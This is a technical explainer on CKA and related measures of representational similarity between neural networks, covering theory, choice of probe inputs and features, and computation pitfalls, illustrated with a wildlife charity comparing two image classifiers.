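CKA is also a ratio of averages, which differs from the average cosine between the two readouts. Suppose each model has one feature and the two features have a correlation of 0.894, so CKA is 0.8. Every readout is a multiple of its model's feature, so the cosine is 0.894 if the two multiples have the same sign and −0.894 otherwise. For normally distributed targets, the signs differ about 15% of the time and the average cosine is 0.63. CKA is higher because the outputs tend to be small when the signs differ. A two-class prediction depends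 only on the sign of the output, so these cases matter more for predicted labels than for CKA. Harvey and colleagues leave the extension from regression to classifiers for future work.

### Two models with different targets

The theorem gives both models the same target, but the charity's developers trained one head on species and the other on habitats. A short calculation covers separate heads if they are random. Give the two models independent linear heads with k₁ and k₂ classes, and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. The average inner product of the two logit Gram matrices is k₁k₂⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩, which is proportional to the numerator of CKA. The average inner product of one model's logit Gram matrix with itself is k(k + 1)Tr((XXᵀ)²) + k(Tr XXᵀ)², which has an additional term. The normalised alignment of the logits is then

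CKA / √( (1 + (1 + R₁)/k₁) (1 + (1 + R₂)/k₂) )

R is the participation ratio, (Tr XXᵀ)²/Tr((XXᵀ)²), which measures how many directions the features effectively use. If R is 10 for both models, the logit alignment is 0.73 times CKA when each model has 30 classes and 0.99 times CKA when each has 1,000. The factor is lower with 30 classes because a few random classes capture only part of what the two sets of features share. Trained heads are not random, so this factor can't be used to correct a real score, but it shows that feature alignment can overstate logit alignment even on average.

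### The average task and the task of interest

An average over targets may say little about any one of them. Suppose the charity has four photographs, and three contrasts divide them into pairs:

| Contrast | Otter, day | Otter, night | Deer, day | Deer, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | + | + | − | − |
| Time of day | + | − | + | − |
| Camera | + | − | − | + |

Both models have a feature for the time of day, with variance 3. Each also has a second feature with variance 1, which is for the animal in the first model and for the camera in the second. CKA is 0.9. The two readouts are identical if the target is the time of day, but if it is the animal, the first readout separates otters from deer while the second gives 0 for every photograph.

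The general form Tr(K_X K_z K_Y) lets a user choose which targets matter. For a single known target z, K_z is zzᵀ, which requires the labels. Without labels, the user can still give some kinds of target more weight. In the example, giving targets along the animal contrast ten times the weight of the other two lowers the normalised average from 0.9 to 0.65. This drop comes entirely from the weighting of targets, since the features are unchanged.

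Harvey and colleagues also work out the best and worst cases. Among all targets of length 1, the largest and smallest values of the agreement zᵀK_XK_Yz are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)

Only the symmetric part of K_XK_Y matters, because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to zᵀK_XK_Yz. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part add up to Tr(K_XK_Y), and their mean is the average agreement over targets of length 1. In the four-photograph example, the eigenvalues are proportional to 9, 0, 0 and 0, so the whole score of 0.9 comes from the time of day.

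The worst case is never above 0, so it cannot reassure a user that the models' outputs are related. Because the features are centred, a target with the same value for every photograph gives two readouts of 0. The worst case can also be negative, as it is for the pair of single-feature models with a CKA of 0.8. If each feature has length 1, the nonzero eigenvalues for that pair are 0.85 and −0.05, and the negative one belongs to a target for which the two readouts have opposite signs. The worst case is useful only after the user has ruled out targets that nobody would care about.

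### Choosing a distribution of tasks

Setting K_z = I includes many such targets. It describes tasks in which somebody tosses a coin for each photograph, so two frames of the same otter taken a second apart are as likely to get different labels as any other pair. *Task Priors*, by Patel and Balestriero (2025), replaces this with a distribution that favours more plausible labellings. It describes a labelling by its one-hot Gram matrix G and gives each possible G a probability proportional to

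exp(Tr(GK)/T)

K holds similarities between the inputs, usually computed from the features of a third model. The temperature T sets how strongly the labellings follow these similarities. The probability that inputs i and j share a class is σ(K_ij/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is 0.88 when K_ij/T is 2 and 0.12 when K_ij/T is −2.

Patel and Balestriero use the distribution to score one model at a time. If L is the Gram matrix of that model's features, the average of Tr(LG) is the sum of L_ij σ(K_ij/T) over all pairs, and the variance has a similar formula. They also sampled two-class labellings of ImageNet photographs, taking K from the image classifier EfficientNet-B5, and trained linear classifiers to predict those labels from the features of 33 models. Models with higher average accuracy tended to have accuracy that varied less from task to task. The means and variances given by the formulas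 followed the same trends, though they did not correlate exactly with measured accuracy.

The same idea can supply K_z for comparing two models. For one-hot labels, summing zzᵀ over the classes gives G, so the average of G under the chosen distribution can serve as K_z. At a very high temperature, labellings into q classes become random, and two different inputs share a class with probability 1/q. K_z is then (1 − 1/q)I plus a matrix whose entries are all 1/q. Centring removes the constant matrix, and the remaining term gives ordinary CKA. Lower temperatures give more weight to targets that follow the groupings in K.

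The formula σ(K_ij/T) treats each pair as independent, which allows impossible labellings, such as one where photographs 1 and 2 share a class, and 2 and 3 share a class, but 1 and 3 do not. Patel and Balestriero avoid this by sampling complete labellings, assigning a class to one input at a time, and a user could average G over such samples. The choice of K also matters a great deal. If the charity takes K from another species classifier, the formula may give habitat labellings a low probability, even though one of the charity's two models predicts habitats.

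### Distances that cover every target

CKA describes an average, but a distance between the readouts can limit how far they differ on any target. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, fit both readouts by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. In the notation above, G is XᵀX/m + λI. They first scale each model's features to a total variance of 1, then define the distance as the largest root-mean-square difference between the two readouts, over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. They compute its square as

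Tr(K_X²) + Tr(K_Y²) − 2Tr(K_XK_Y)

Computing the distance requires only the two models' features on unlabelled inputs. The distance is 0 only if one model's features are a rotation or reflection of the other's.

The formula is in general only an upper bound on the largest difference, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues present the two as equal. Their proof moves the maximum over targets inside an average over inputs, which can make the result larger. The true maximum is the largest absolute eigenvalue of K_X − K_Y, whereas the computed distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. If 100 eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are 0, the computed distance is ten times the true maximum. A small distance still guarantees a small difference for ridge regression. However, the eigenvalues of K_X and K_Y all lie between 0 and 1, so the true maximum cannot exceed 1,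 and a computed distance above 1 places no further limit on it.

The penalty λ controls how much the low-variance directions count. GULP gives a direction with variance μ the weight μ/(μ + λ), whereas CKA gives it a weight proportional to μ. In the four-photograph example, where CKA was 0.9, the scaled variances are 0.75 and 0.25. With λ = 0.01, the largest difference between the readouts is 0.96 and the computed distance is 1.36, which is large enough to reveal the missing animal feature. With λ = 1, these values fall to 0.20 and 0.28 because the heavier penalty shrinks every readout towards 0. As λ grows, GULP's weights become nearly proportional to μ, as in CKA.

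The *Uniform Kernel Prober* of Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025) extends GULP to readouts that are not linear. The user chooses a kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and applies it to every pair of feature vectors. The method then fits the readouts by ridge regression with that kernel. If K_φ and K_ψ are the resulting Gram matrices for n inputs, the squared distance is the sum of the squared entries of

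K_φ(K_φ + nλI)⁻¹ − K_ψ(K_ψ + nλI)⁻¹

With a linear kernel, the distance is GULP again. The distance is 0 only if the two models give the same kernel value for every pair of inputs. The proof exchanges the maximum and the average in the same way, so this distance is also an upper bound.

Choosing a kernel means assuming something about which heads are plausible. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur recommend a Gaussian kernel when rotating an image should not change the answer. But the kernel acts on features, so rotating the feature vectors does not change its value, while rotating the image may. In one experiment, they trained 50 networks on handwritten digits, gave the images random labels, and fitted Gaussian-kernel readouts. Their distance tracked the differences between these readouts much better than linear CKA did. CKA with a Gaussian kernel did about as well, so the advantage came mainly from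 matching the kernel to the readouts.

| Measure | Readouts it assumes | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Linear, with a penalty on the weights only | Average agreement over random targets, from 0 to 1 |
| GULP | Linear ridge regression | Upper bound on the difference for any target |
| Uniform kernel prober | Ridge regression with a chosen kernel | The same bound, for readouts that may be curved |

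All three are based on regression, whereas a classifier usually ends in a softmax. Boix-Adserà and colleagues report that in preliminary tests GULP no longer predicted differences in performance when they replaced linear regression with logistic regression, which is closer to how developers train real heads.

### Similar features and similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, ask what similar features imply about any task, without averaging. Their definitions use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which measures how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the features of two models. They are functionally similar for a task with labels Y if

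I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

so that neither model's features add anything about the labels to what the other's already provide. They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input itself in place of Y. "Similar" here means exactly equivalent in information.

Representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. When the input determines the label, any information about the label is also information about the input. If Z₂ adds nothing about the input once Z₁ is known, it adds nothing about the label either. The same reasoning applies to coarser labels, so two models that are functionally similar for species are also functionally similar for families of species.

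Two models can be functionally similar without being representationally similar, because their features may also encode variation that is irrelevant to the task. For example, both may carry identical information about the species while one also encodes the brightness of the photograph and the other the camera angle. For the charity, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the models' predictions are unrelated.

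These definitions ignore how hard the information is to extract, so Almudévar and Ortega also give versions restricted to a family of maps, such as linear ones. For representational similarity, they find the map in the family that best predicts one model's features from the other's and measure the share of variance it explains (R²). They do this in both directions and take the lower value. For functional similarity, they use stitching. They train a map from the first model's features to the second's, pass the result through the second model's head, and divide the accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy, again taking the lower of the two directions. If a map in the family reproduces the second model's features exactly, the second head receives its usual input and gives its usual output, so accuracy does not change.

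They tested this on 58 image classifiers, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. The share of pairs with an accuracy ratio above 0.95 approached 1 as R² approached 1, whether the maps were rotations, rotations with one overall scaling, or unrestricted linear maps with an added constant. Many pairs with low R² also had ratios above 0.95, as expected from the argument about nuisance variation. Every comparison involved two models trained on the same data set, either both fully connected or both convolutional. The results therefore do not cover transformers, or pairs with different label sets like the charity's.

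### Why a CKA of 0.8 is not a guarantee

When the CKA is exactly 1, the theorem applies to the probe inputs. The two centred Gram matrices are proportional, so one model's features are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, after padding the shorter vectors with zeros if necessary. Any linear head for one model therefore has an equivalent for the other.

For scores below 1, the theorem gives no rate at which function degrades as similarity falls, and no general rate exists in terms of CKA. Suppose the first model has two uncorrelated features, with 99% and 1% of the variance, and the second model has only the larger one. Their CKA is 0.99995. If the smaller feature separates otters from beavers and the larger one is unrelated to that distinction, a linear head can separate them perfectly using the first model's features, but no head can do so using the second's. This remains true as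 the smaller feature's variance shrinks and CKA gets arbitrarily close to 1. At a score of 0.8, the missing feature could account for far more of the variance.

The experiment does not provide the missing guarantee either, because it measures similarity with R² rather than CKA. The two measures were closely related in the fully connected networks, where a fit between CKA and the similarity under rotation and scaling had an R² of 0.937. However, Almudévar and Ortega did not make that comparison for convolutional networks, and they describe CKA as only an empirical proxy.

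An accuracy ratio of 0.95 also allows considerable disagreement. If the second model is normally 90% accurate, the stitched version may be only 85.5% accurate. If the two make their errors on different photographs, their predictions differ on 24.5% of all photographs.

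## Choosing the probe inputs and the features

The results in the previous section hold only for the inputs the user ran through both models and the vectors the user took from each model. Before computing a score, the user therefore has to choose the probe inputs and decide which vectors inside each model to use as its features. Either choice can greatly change the score.

### Inputs that separate what the models separate

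Suppose the charity has photographs of otters, beavers, deer and foxes. One model separates water animals (otters and beavers) from land animals (deer and foxes). The other separates predators (otters and foxes) from plant-eaters (beavers and deer). Both models are always right. The CKA between their labels depends entirely on which photographs the charity uses:

| Photographs in the probe set | CKA between the labels |
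|---|---|
| Otters and deer, in equal numbers | 1 |
| 45% otters, 45% deer, 5% beavers, 5% foxes | 0.64 |
| All four animals, in equal numbers | 0 |
| Otters and beavers only | Undefined |

If the charity used only photographs of otters and deer, it would conclude that the two models do the same thing, because they don't differ on any of those photographs. If it used only otters and beavers, the first model would give every photograph the same label, so its centred label vectors would all be zero and the formula would divide 0 by 0. Using features would hide this problem, because they still vary with brightness, posture and background. The charity would get an ordinary-looking number that mostly reflects this nuisance variation.

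The second row shows that the proportions of the classes matter, as well as whether every class is covered. If the charity wants to know how related the outputs will be in its daily work, it should sample photographs in the proportions they arrive in. If rare animals matter as much as common ones, it should include more photographs of rare animals. It has no labels to sample by, but it can spread the sample over cameras, seasons and times of day.

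Things that usually appear together cause a related difficulty. Most otter photographs contain water, so a model that responds to otters and a model that responds to water will group the photographs similarly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues generated images that produced the same features in one model as real images did, but broke up the usual combinations of visual features. On these images, that model's CKA with other models fell sharply. For the charity, the high score on ordinary photographs is accurate, because the two outputs are related there, but it would be misleading for a photograph of an otter crossing a road.

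In their image experiment, Huang and colleagues used ten held-out images from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 but trained each model on only 30 of them. For two typical models, about 9% of the probe images belong to classes that both models learned, and 49% to classes that neither learned. Scores from such a set depend heavily on how the models respond to unfamiliar images, for which neural collapse does not guarantee that features and predictions match.

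### How much the choice of text matters

Huang and colleagues checked the effect of the probe text on 34 language-model checkpoints. They computed a 34-by-34 table of KA between every pair of checkpoints, using the training part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then recomputed the table on increasingly large subsets of the text, each containing all the smaller ones. As the subsets grew, the tables quickly approached the one from the full text. The. speed is the useful finding, because the largest subset is the full text and its table had to match.

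Next, they built a second table from 10,000 news sentences. Its cosine similarity to the Wikipedia table was 0.98. They also treated each table as the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.76, which they considered small compared with the range they had seen when varying the amount of text. They concluded that the scores are reasonably robust to the size and genre of the probe text.

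That conclusion applies to the table as a whole more than to any one pair of models. Every KA is between 0 and 1, and both tables have ones on the diagonal, so their cosine is high almost automatically. If the scores between different checkpoints average 0.7 in both tables, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cosine is 0.98 even if a pair's score on Wikipedia has no relation to its score on news.

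The KL divergence only loosely limits how far a single pair's score can move. The divergence for two of the 34 variables cannot exceed the divergence for all of them, but a pair that scored 0.5 on news could still have scored anything from 0 to 0.95 on Wikipedia without the divergence exceeding 0.76. The test covers only two kinds of edited English prose, so someone comparing models on source code or medical notes can't rely on it. It also doesn't measure whether either table matches the models' predictions.

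### Whether a score carries over to other inputs

Kornblith and colleagues made a similar check with images. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, then compared corresponding layers on both test sets. Networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones, and trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones. However, both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, so switching between them is a mild test.

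Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ran a much broader study, computing CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image data sets. The same pair could score quite differently on two data sets, but the relative positions of the pairs were more consistent. The correlation between scores on one data set and scores on another averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of data sets. Scores on one data set thus account for a little over half of the variance in scores on another.

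Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity had stable scores, while pairs in the middle varied most. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Models trained to predict labels, like the charity's two, were the least consistent, especially when compared with models trained on images and captions. Scores on data sets of aircraft and of medical images agreed poorly with scores on almost all the others. All 64 models were trained on large, varied collections, and Ciernik and colleagues found that training on less varied data noticeably affected consistency. A mid-range score for two specialised classifiers is therefore the kind least likely to hold on new photographs.

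In the same study, a varied sample of 10,000 inputs was enough to estimate CKA accurately for a data set as large as ImageNet, which has over a million images. A narrower data set may need fewer. Using too few inputs also biases the score upwards, a problem the next section covers.

### When the inputs themselves are similar

Two nearly identical photographs will have nearly identical features in almost any network. If both Gram matrices reflect the similarity of the inputs, they match even when the models have nothing else in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with the first layer of a ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 20 images. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained one. The CKA between the random networks was 0.99, higher than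 the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images.

Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix K that the inputs explain. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw pixels, the corrected matrix is

K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

This α is the regression coefficient of K on K₀. After removing any negative eigenvalues from the corrected matrices, they computed CKA as usual. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which is the expected order.

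The correction helps much less near the output. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all of them did with the corrected version of CKA, compared with either none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, at most 4% did with the corrected version. They suspect that the high-level features really differ because the two data sets have different classes, but they also note that the effect of the inputs may not be simply additive in deep layers. The subtraction can also remove real agreement, for example when both models separate day from night, because that difference is also present in the pixels.

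For the charity, the better remedy is to avoid near-duplicates. Camera traps often take bursts, and ten frames of one deer are not independent inputs. Suppose two unrelated models each map all the frames of a burst to a single random point in 2,048 dimensions. On 1,000 photographs from 100 bursts of ten, the CKA is about 0.95, even with the debiased estimator. On 1,000 photographs of separate scenes, the same estimator would give about 0. The estimator corrects for the small number of photographs, but not for the even smaller number of scenes. Artificial copies have the same effect. Huang and colleagues enlarged their set of 1,000 probe images with versions rotated by 5, 10 and 15 degrees in each direction, which adds many pairs of images whose features would be similar in any model.

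### Which layer to use

The features are usually taken from the vector that the head receives. The argument for replacing predictions with features assumes that only one linear map separates the features from the logits, which isn't true of any earlier layer. Earlier layers also carry less information about the task. In the CIFAR experiment, networks with different label sets had similar early layers, so a score from those layers would overstate how related the outputs are. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, shared structure in only about ten directions at the last layer before the head, which had 64 features.

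Klabunde and colleagues recommend comparing all layers for completeness, and describe the layer before the head as a reasonable compromise when that is impractical. Extra layers add little for estimating predictions, and choosing the one with the highest score would bias the result.

Many language models normalise their final vector before the head multiplies it, so the user should take the normalised vector. For most self-supervised image models, which have no label head, Ciernik and colleagues used the pooled output of the last layer. They note that this output may be further from the model's task than the corresponding layer of a classifier.

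### One vector for each input

A convolutional network describes an image with a grid of vectors, one for each region. The head of a ResNet receives the average of these vectors, so the average is the natural choice of feature. Flattening the grid into one long vector makes the inner product compare each region only with the same region of the other image, so two photographs with an otter on opposite sides of the frame would look unrelated. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) makes this criticism of similarity matrices built from unpooled grids, and argues that the measure should ignore where things appear in the image.

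Language models produce a vector for every token, and how to use these vectors depends on the task. If the model predicts the next token, its head acts at every position, so each position can count as an input. If it classifies whole documents, the features should be whatever its head receives, which is often the vector of one special token or the mean of all the token vectors.

When there is no such head to copy, the researcher has to choose a pooling rule. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its final-layer features with those of a vision model for the corresponding images. Debiased CKA was 0.184 with the mean over the prompt's tokens and 0.410 with the mean over 128 tokens generated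 in reply. Averaging helped only for the generated tokens. The mean over the prompt did no better than the best single tokens near its end, because the model computes each token's vector without access to later tokens, so the early vectors lack most of the caption.

This experiment used a set of image features as its reference, so it does not show which rule best estimates prediction alignment. Generated text is also awkward for comparing two language models, because each model would write its own continuation and the two sets of features would describe different texts. Running both models on the same fixed text avoids this.

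### Matching words across tokenizers

Two language models may produce different numbers of vectors for the same text, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One may keep "riverbank" whole while another splits it into "river" and "bank", so the user has to match the vectors up. Huang and colleagues treated each word as one input and represented it by the vector of its last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first vector computed from the complete word.

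The rule makes the Gram matrices the same size but does not make the models' inputs identical. Huang and colleagues found that two checkpoints called gpt and gpt2 scored as very different, although both were trained to predict the next token. They suspected that the different tokenizers were the cause and left the question for future work. One could test this by comparing the models only on sentences in which both tokenizers leave every word whole. If the score stayed low, word splitting could not be the main cause.

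### A few very large features

Another possible cause is that a few features dominate the inner products. Suppose a model has 768 uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The large feature has 54% of the total variance but accounts for 99.9% of ⟨K, K⟩, because CKA uses squared variances. If the other model has a similar large feature, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between those two features, and the other 767 barely affect it.

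Real language models come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each feature contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens of Wikipedia text in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the final layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 features contributed 97% of it. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, a single feature contributed more than 99%. When they removed one feature from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones.

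These features, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. They affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the similarities. Setting the dominant features of the final layer to zero barely changed the predicted probabilities in GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the gap between the effect on similarities and the effect on predictions was smaller. Huang and colleagues neither centred nor rescaled their features, so such features could have lowered the score between gpt and gpt2 regardless of any effect from the tokenizers.

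Centring removes a feature's large mean but not its large variance, and in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet a few features still dominated after centring. Standardising works better there. It subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every feature has a variance of 1. In almost all layers of the four models, standardised features matched human judgements of word similarity better than the original features did. This is encouraging, though the test used human judgements rather than the models' predictions.

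Whether standardising brings the score closer to prediction alignment depends on the head. If we divide a feature by its standard deviation, we must multiply the head's weights for that feature by the same number to keep the logits unchanged. For example, two features might have standard deviations of 30 and 1, and perpendicular weight vectors in the head. If those vectors have lengths of 1/30 and 1, the head has a condition number of 30 for the original features and 1 for the standardised ones, so standardising makes the features a perfect substitute for the logits. If both lengths are 1, the condition numbers are reversed and standardising makes the features a worse substitute. The experiment on GPT-2 and XLNet suggests that their heads are closer to the first case. For an unfamiliar model with no head, the charity can't tell which case applies, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that normalising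 without knowledge of the features can be counterproductive.

Another treatment, used by Wang and colleagues, is to limit extreme feature values to the 95th percentile of absolute values, then scale each input's vector to length 1. Scaling alone would not be enough, because a vector with one huge feature would still point almost entirely along that feature. For text, leaving out full stops and the first token of each passage also helps, because it removes much of what the rogue dimensions respond to.

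### A procedure

1. Write down the distinctions that each model is supposed to make, as far as its documentation allows, and the kind of input on which the answer matters.
2. Sample probe inputs from that source so that they cover both sets of distinctions, and keep only one from each group of near-duplicates. Set aside a second sample from a different source, such as other cameras or another genre of text.
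3. Take the vector that each head receives, or would receive, and fix the pooling and word-matching rules before looking at any score.
4. List the variance of every feature. If a few features hold much of the total, compute the score both with and without standardising.
5. Repeat the calculation on the second sample. If the answer depends on the sample or on standardising, report all the values instead of picking one.

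Anyone who publishes a score should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it:

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact checkpoint names and versions |
| Probe inputs | Source, sampling rule, number of inputs, and number of separate scenes or documents |
| Preparation | Image size and cropping, or tokenizer and maximum text length |
| Features | Layer name, whether before or after the final normalisation, and number of features |
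| Pooling | Rule for combining regions or tokens, and for matching split words |
| Rescaling | Centring, standardising, clipping, and any inputs or features left out |

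## Computing the score

Once the charity has chosen its photographs and layers, it can compute the score from two tables of numbers. But with few probe inputs, the usual formula can give two unrelated models a score near 1.

### The calculation in order

1. Run both models on the same m inputs, in the same order. Store the first model's features in a matrix X with m rows and d₁ columns, and the second model's in a matrix Y with m rows and d₂ columns.
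2. Subtract from every column its own mean over the m inputs.
3. Compute XᵀY, XᵀX and YᵀY.
4. Calculate

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

Two quick tests catch most programming errors. First, comparing the features from two runs of the same model must give a score of 1, which it won't if the software shuffles the photographs between runs. Second, multiplying all of one model's features by 10, or adding the same vector to its features for every input, must leave the score unchanged. Adding the vector will change the score if the program subtracts the mean of each row instead of each column. The formula printed by Huang and colleagues fails both tests because it omits the square root.

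The definition of CKA uses two Gram matrices, but none appears in these steps. The identity from Kornblith and colleagues described earlier makes them unnecessary:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = Tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖²

The middle step moves Yᵀ from the end of the product to the front, which does not change the trace. To illustrate the identity, suppose X and Y hold uncentred one-hot labels. Then XᵀY counts how many inputs have each combination of labels. For (A,A,B,B) and (A,B,A,B), all four combinations occur once, so the squared counts add up to 4, which is also the number of positions where both Gram matrices contain a one.

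### Which matrices to build

The Gram matrices have m rows and columns, and building both takes m²(d₁ + d₂) multiplications. The three matrices in step 3 have d₁ or d₂ rows and columns and take m(d₁d₂ + d₁² + d₂²). If both models have d features, step 3 is cheaper whenever m is larger than 1.5d. For two models with 2,048 features each, storing every number in four bytes, the costs are:

| Probe inputs | Multiplications, Gram matrices | Memory, Gram matrices | Multiplications, step 3 | Memory, step 3 |
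|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 8 MB | 13 billion | 50 MB |
| 20,000 | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 GB | 0.25 trillion | 50 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 4,100 trillion | 8 TB | 13 trillion | 50 MB |

Step 3 also works in batches. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the uncentred feature vectors of input i, and x̄ and ȳ are their means, then

XᵀY = Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ − m x̄ȳᵀ

so a program can go through the photographs once, add to a running total, and discard the features. When the means are large compared with the variation, the subtraction loses accuracy, and the program should keep its totals in double precision.

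With many models, Gram matrices can take less computation even when m is well above 1.5d, because each one can be reused in every comparison that involves its model. Huang and colleagues compared 100 models, or 4,950 pairs, in their image experiment, using about 7,000 images including the rotated copies. Building and comparing 100 Gram matrices takes about 10 trillion multiplications, while computing XᵀY separately for each pair takes about 150 trillion. With either method, running the networks usually takes more computation than comparing them. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications for one standard-size photograph, or 80 trillion for 20,000.

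### What goes wrong without centring

The floor described earlier, the score uncentred KA gives unrelated labellings, is 1/k when both have k equally common classes. It falls from 0.5 for two classes to 0.03 for 30, so centring matters little for labels with many classes. It still matters for the features of models with many classes, because features often have a large mean, which raises the uncentred score far more.

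If every feature vector is the sum of a fixed mean vector and some variation around it, the squared length of the mean appears in every entry of the Gram matrix. A long mean makes all the entries nearly equal in both models, and KA approaches 1. For two unrelated models, each with d uncorrelated features of equal variance, let M be the squared length of the mean vector and V the total variance. With many inputs,

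KA ≈ 1 / (1 + 2V/(dM) + V²/(dM²))

With 2,048 features, KA is 0.94 even if M is only a tenth of V. CKA is close to 0 in the same case.

Image classifiers often have such means because many end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Every feature, and therefore every inner product, is then zero or positive. If each of 2,048 features is a standard normal variable passed through a ReLU, M is 0.47 times V, and two unrelated models have a KA of 0.996. Real features vary in fewer directions, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

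Huang and colleagues did not centre their ResNet-50 features, which come after a ReLU and so have large means. They found that their 100 image tasks were about equally distant from one another, unlike their language tasks, and suggested that the space of vision tasks may be fundamentally different. The large means may have made the distances more even. The design of the experiment may have too, since any two random sets of 30 classes out of 100 share about nine classes.

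Many programs describe the centred numerator as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(K, L) = Tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)², where H = I − 11ᵀ/m

Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides centres it. The program then divides HSIC(K, L) by √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)) to get CKA, and the factor (m − 1)² cancels.

### Linear or Gaussian kernel

HSIC can also be computed with measures of similarity other than the inner product, which is known as the linear kernel. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel introduced earlier, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. This kernel requires building the Gram matrices, because the shortcut through XᵀY works only for the linear kernel.

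Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that multiplying all the features by a constant does not affect the score. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one by default.

The bandwidth σ matters most at its extremes. When σ is much larger than all the distances, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/2σ². Centring removes every part of this except x·x′/σ², so the score approaches linear CKA. When σ is very small, each input is similar only to itself, so both Gram matrices are close to the identity and any two models score close to 1. When σ is a fifth of the median distance, a typical pair of inputs has a similarity of only 0.000004. If someone tries several bandwidths and reports the highest score, that score could be high only because σ was small.

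A Gaussian kernel can detect relations that a linear one misses. Suppose one model has a single feature, distributed symmetrically around 0, and the other has the square of that feature. With many inputs, linear CKA is 0 because the two features are uncorrelated, while Gaussian CKA is positive because the first feature determines the second. The higher score may not be more useful, however. If the first model's head separates two classes by the sign of its feature, its labels are unrelated to anything the second model can predict. The argument that connects features to logits relies on inner products and has no counterpart for the distances that a Gaussian kernel uses, so the linear kernel is the better default for models with linear heads.

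Computing both scores can still be useful because it partially tests for neural collapse without labels. If a model has fully collapsed on the probe inputs, the distance between two inputs is 0 within a class and the same for every pair of classes. The Gaussian Gram matrix then contains only two different values and, after centring, is a multiple of the centred label matrix, just like the linear one. If both models have collapsed, the two kernels therefore give the same score, so if the scores clearly differ, at least one model has not collapsed on these inputs. A large σ also makes the scores agree, so agreement does not establish that the models have collapsed.

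Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) argue in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* that CKA ignores the manifold, or curved surface, on which features may lie, and that it behaves differently at different scales of data. They propose a version that includes the manifold's geometry in the alignment. Their method is meant for comparing representations, not for estimating the output of a linear head.

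### Why few inputs raise the score

Centring does not remove every source of spurious similarity. Let the features of two models be independent standard normal numbers, d of them for each of m inputs. The correct score is 0. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the squared length of a feature vector, which is d on average, and each off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and variance d. The expected values of the sums in the cosine are

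```
E⟨K, L⟩ = m d²
E⟨K, K⟩ = m(d² + 2d) + m(m − 1)d = m d (m + d + 1)
```

Only the diagonal contributes to the first line, because the off-diagonal products average to 0. Dividing the first line by the second gives

expected score ≈ d / (m + d + 1)

This is approximate because it divides two averages instead of averaging the ratio. Centring reduces m by one, which makes no practical difference. With 8,192 features, the expected score is 0.976 for 200 inputs, 0.80 for 2,000 and 0.29 for 20,000.

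When there are many more features than inputs, random feature vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. Both Gram matrices are then close to d times the identity, and the models match only in that each input resembles itself. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with random features in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* and measured the predicted score of 0.976 for 200 inputs and 8,192 features. They note that REEF, a published method for tracing copied language models, uses 200 probe inputs.

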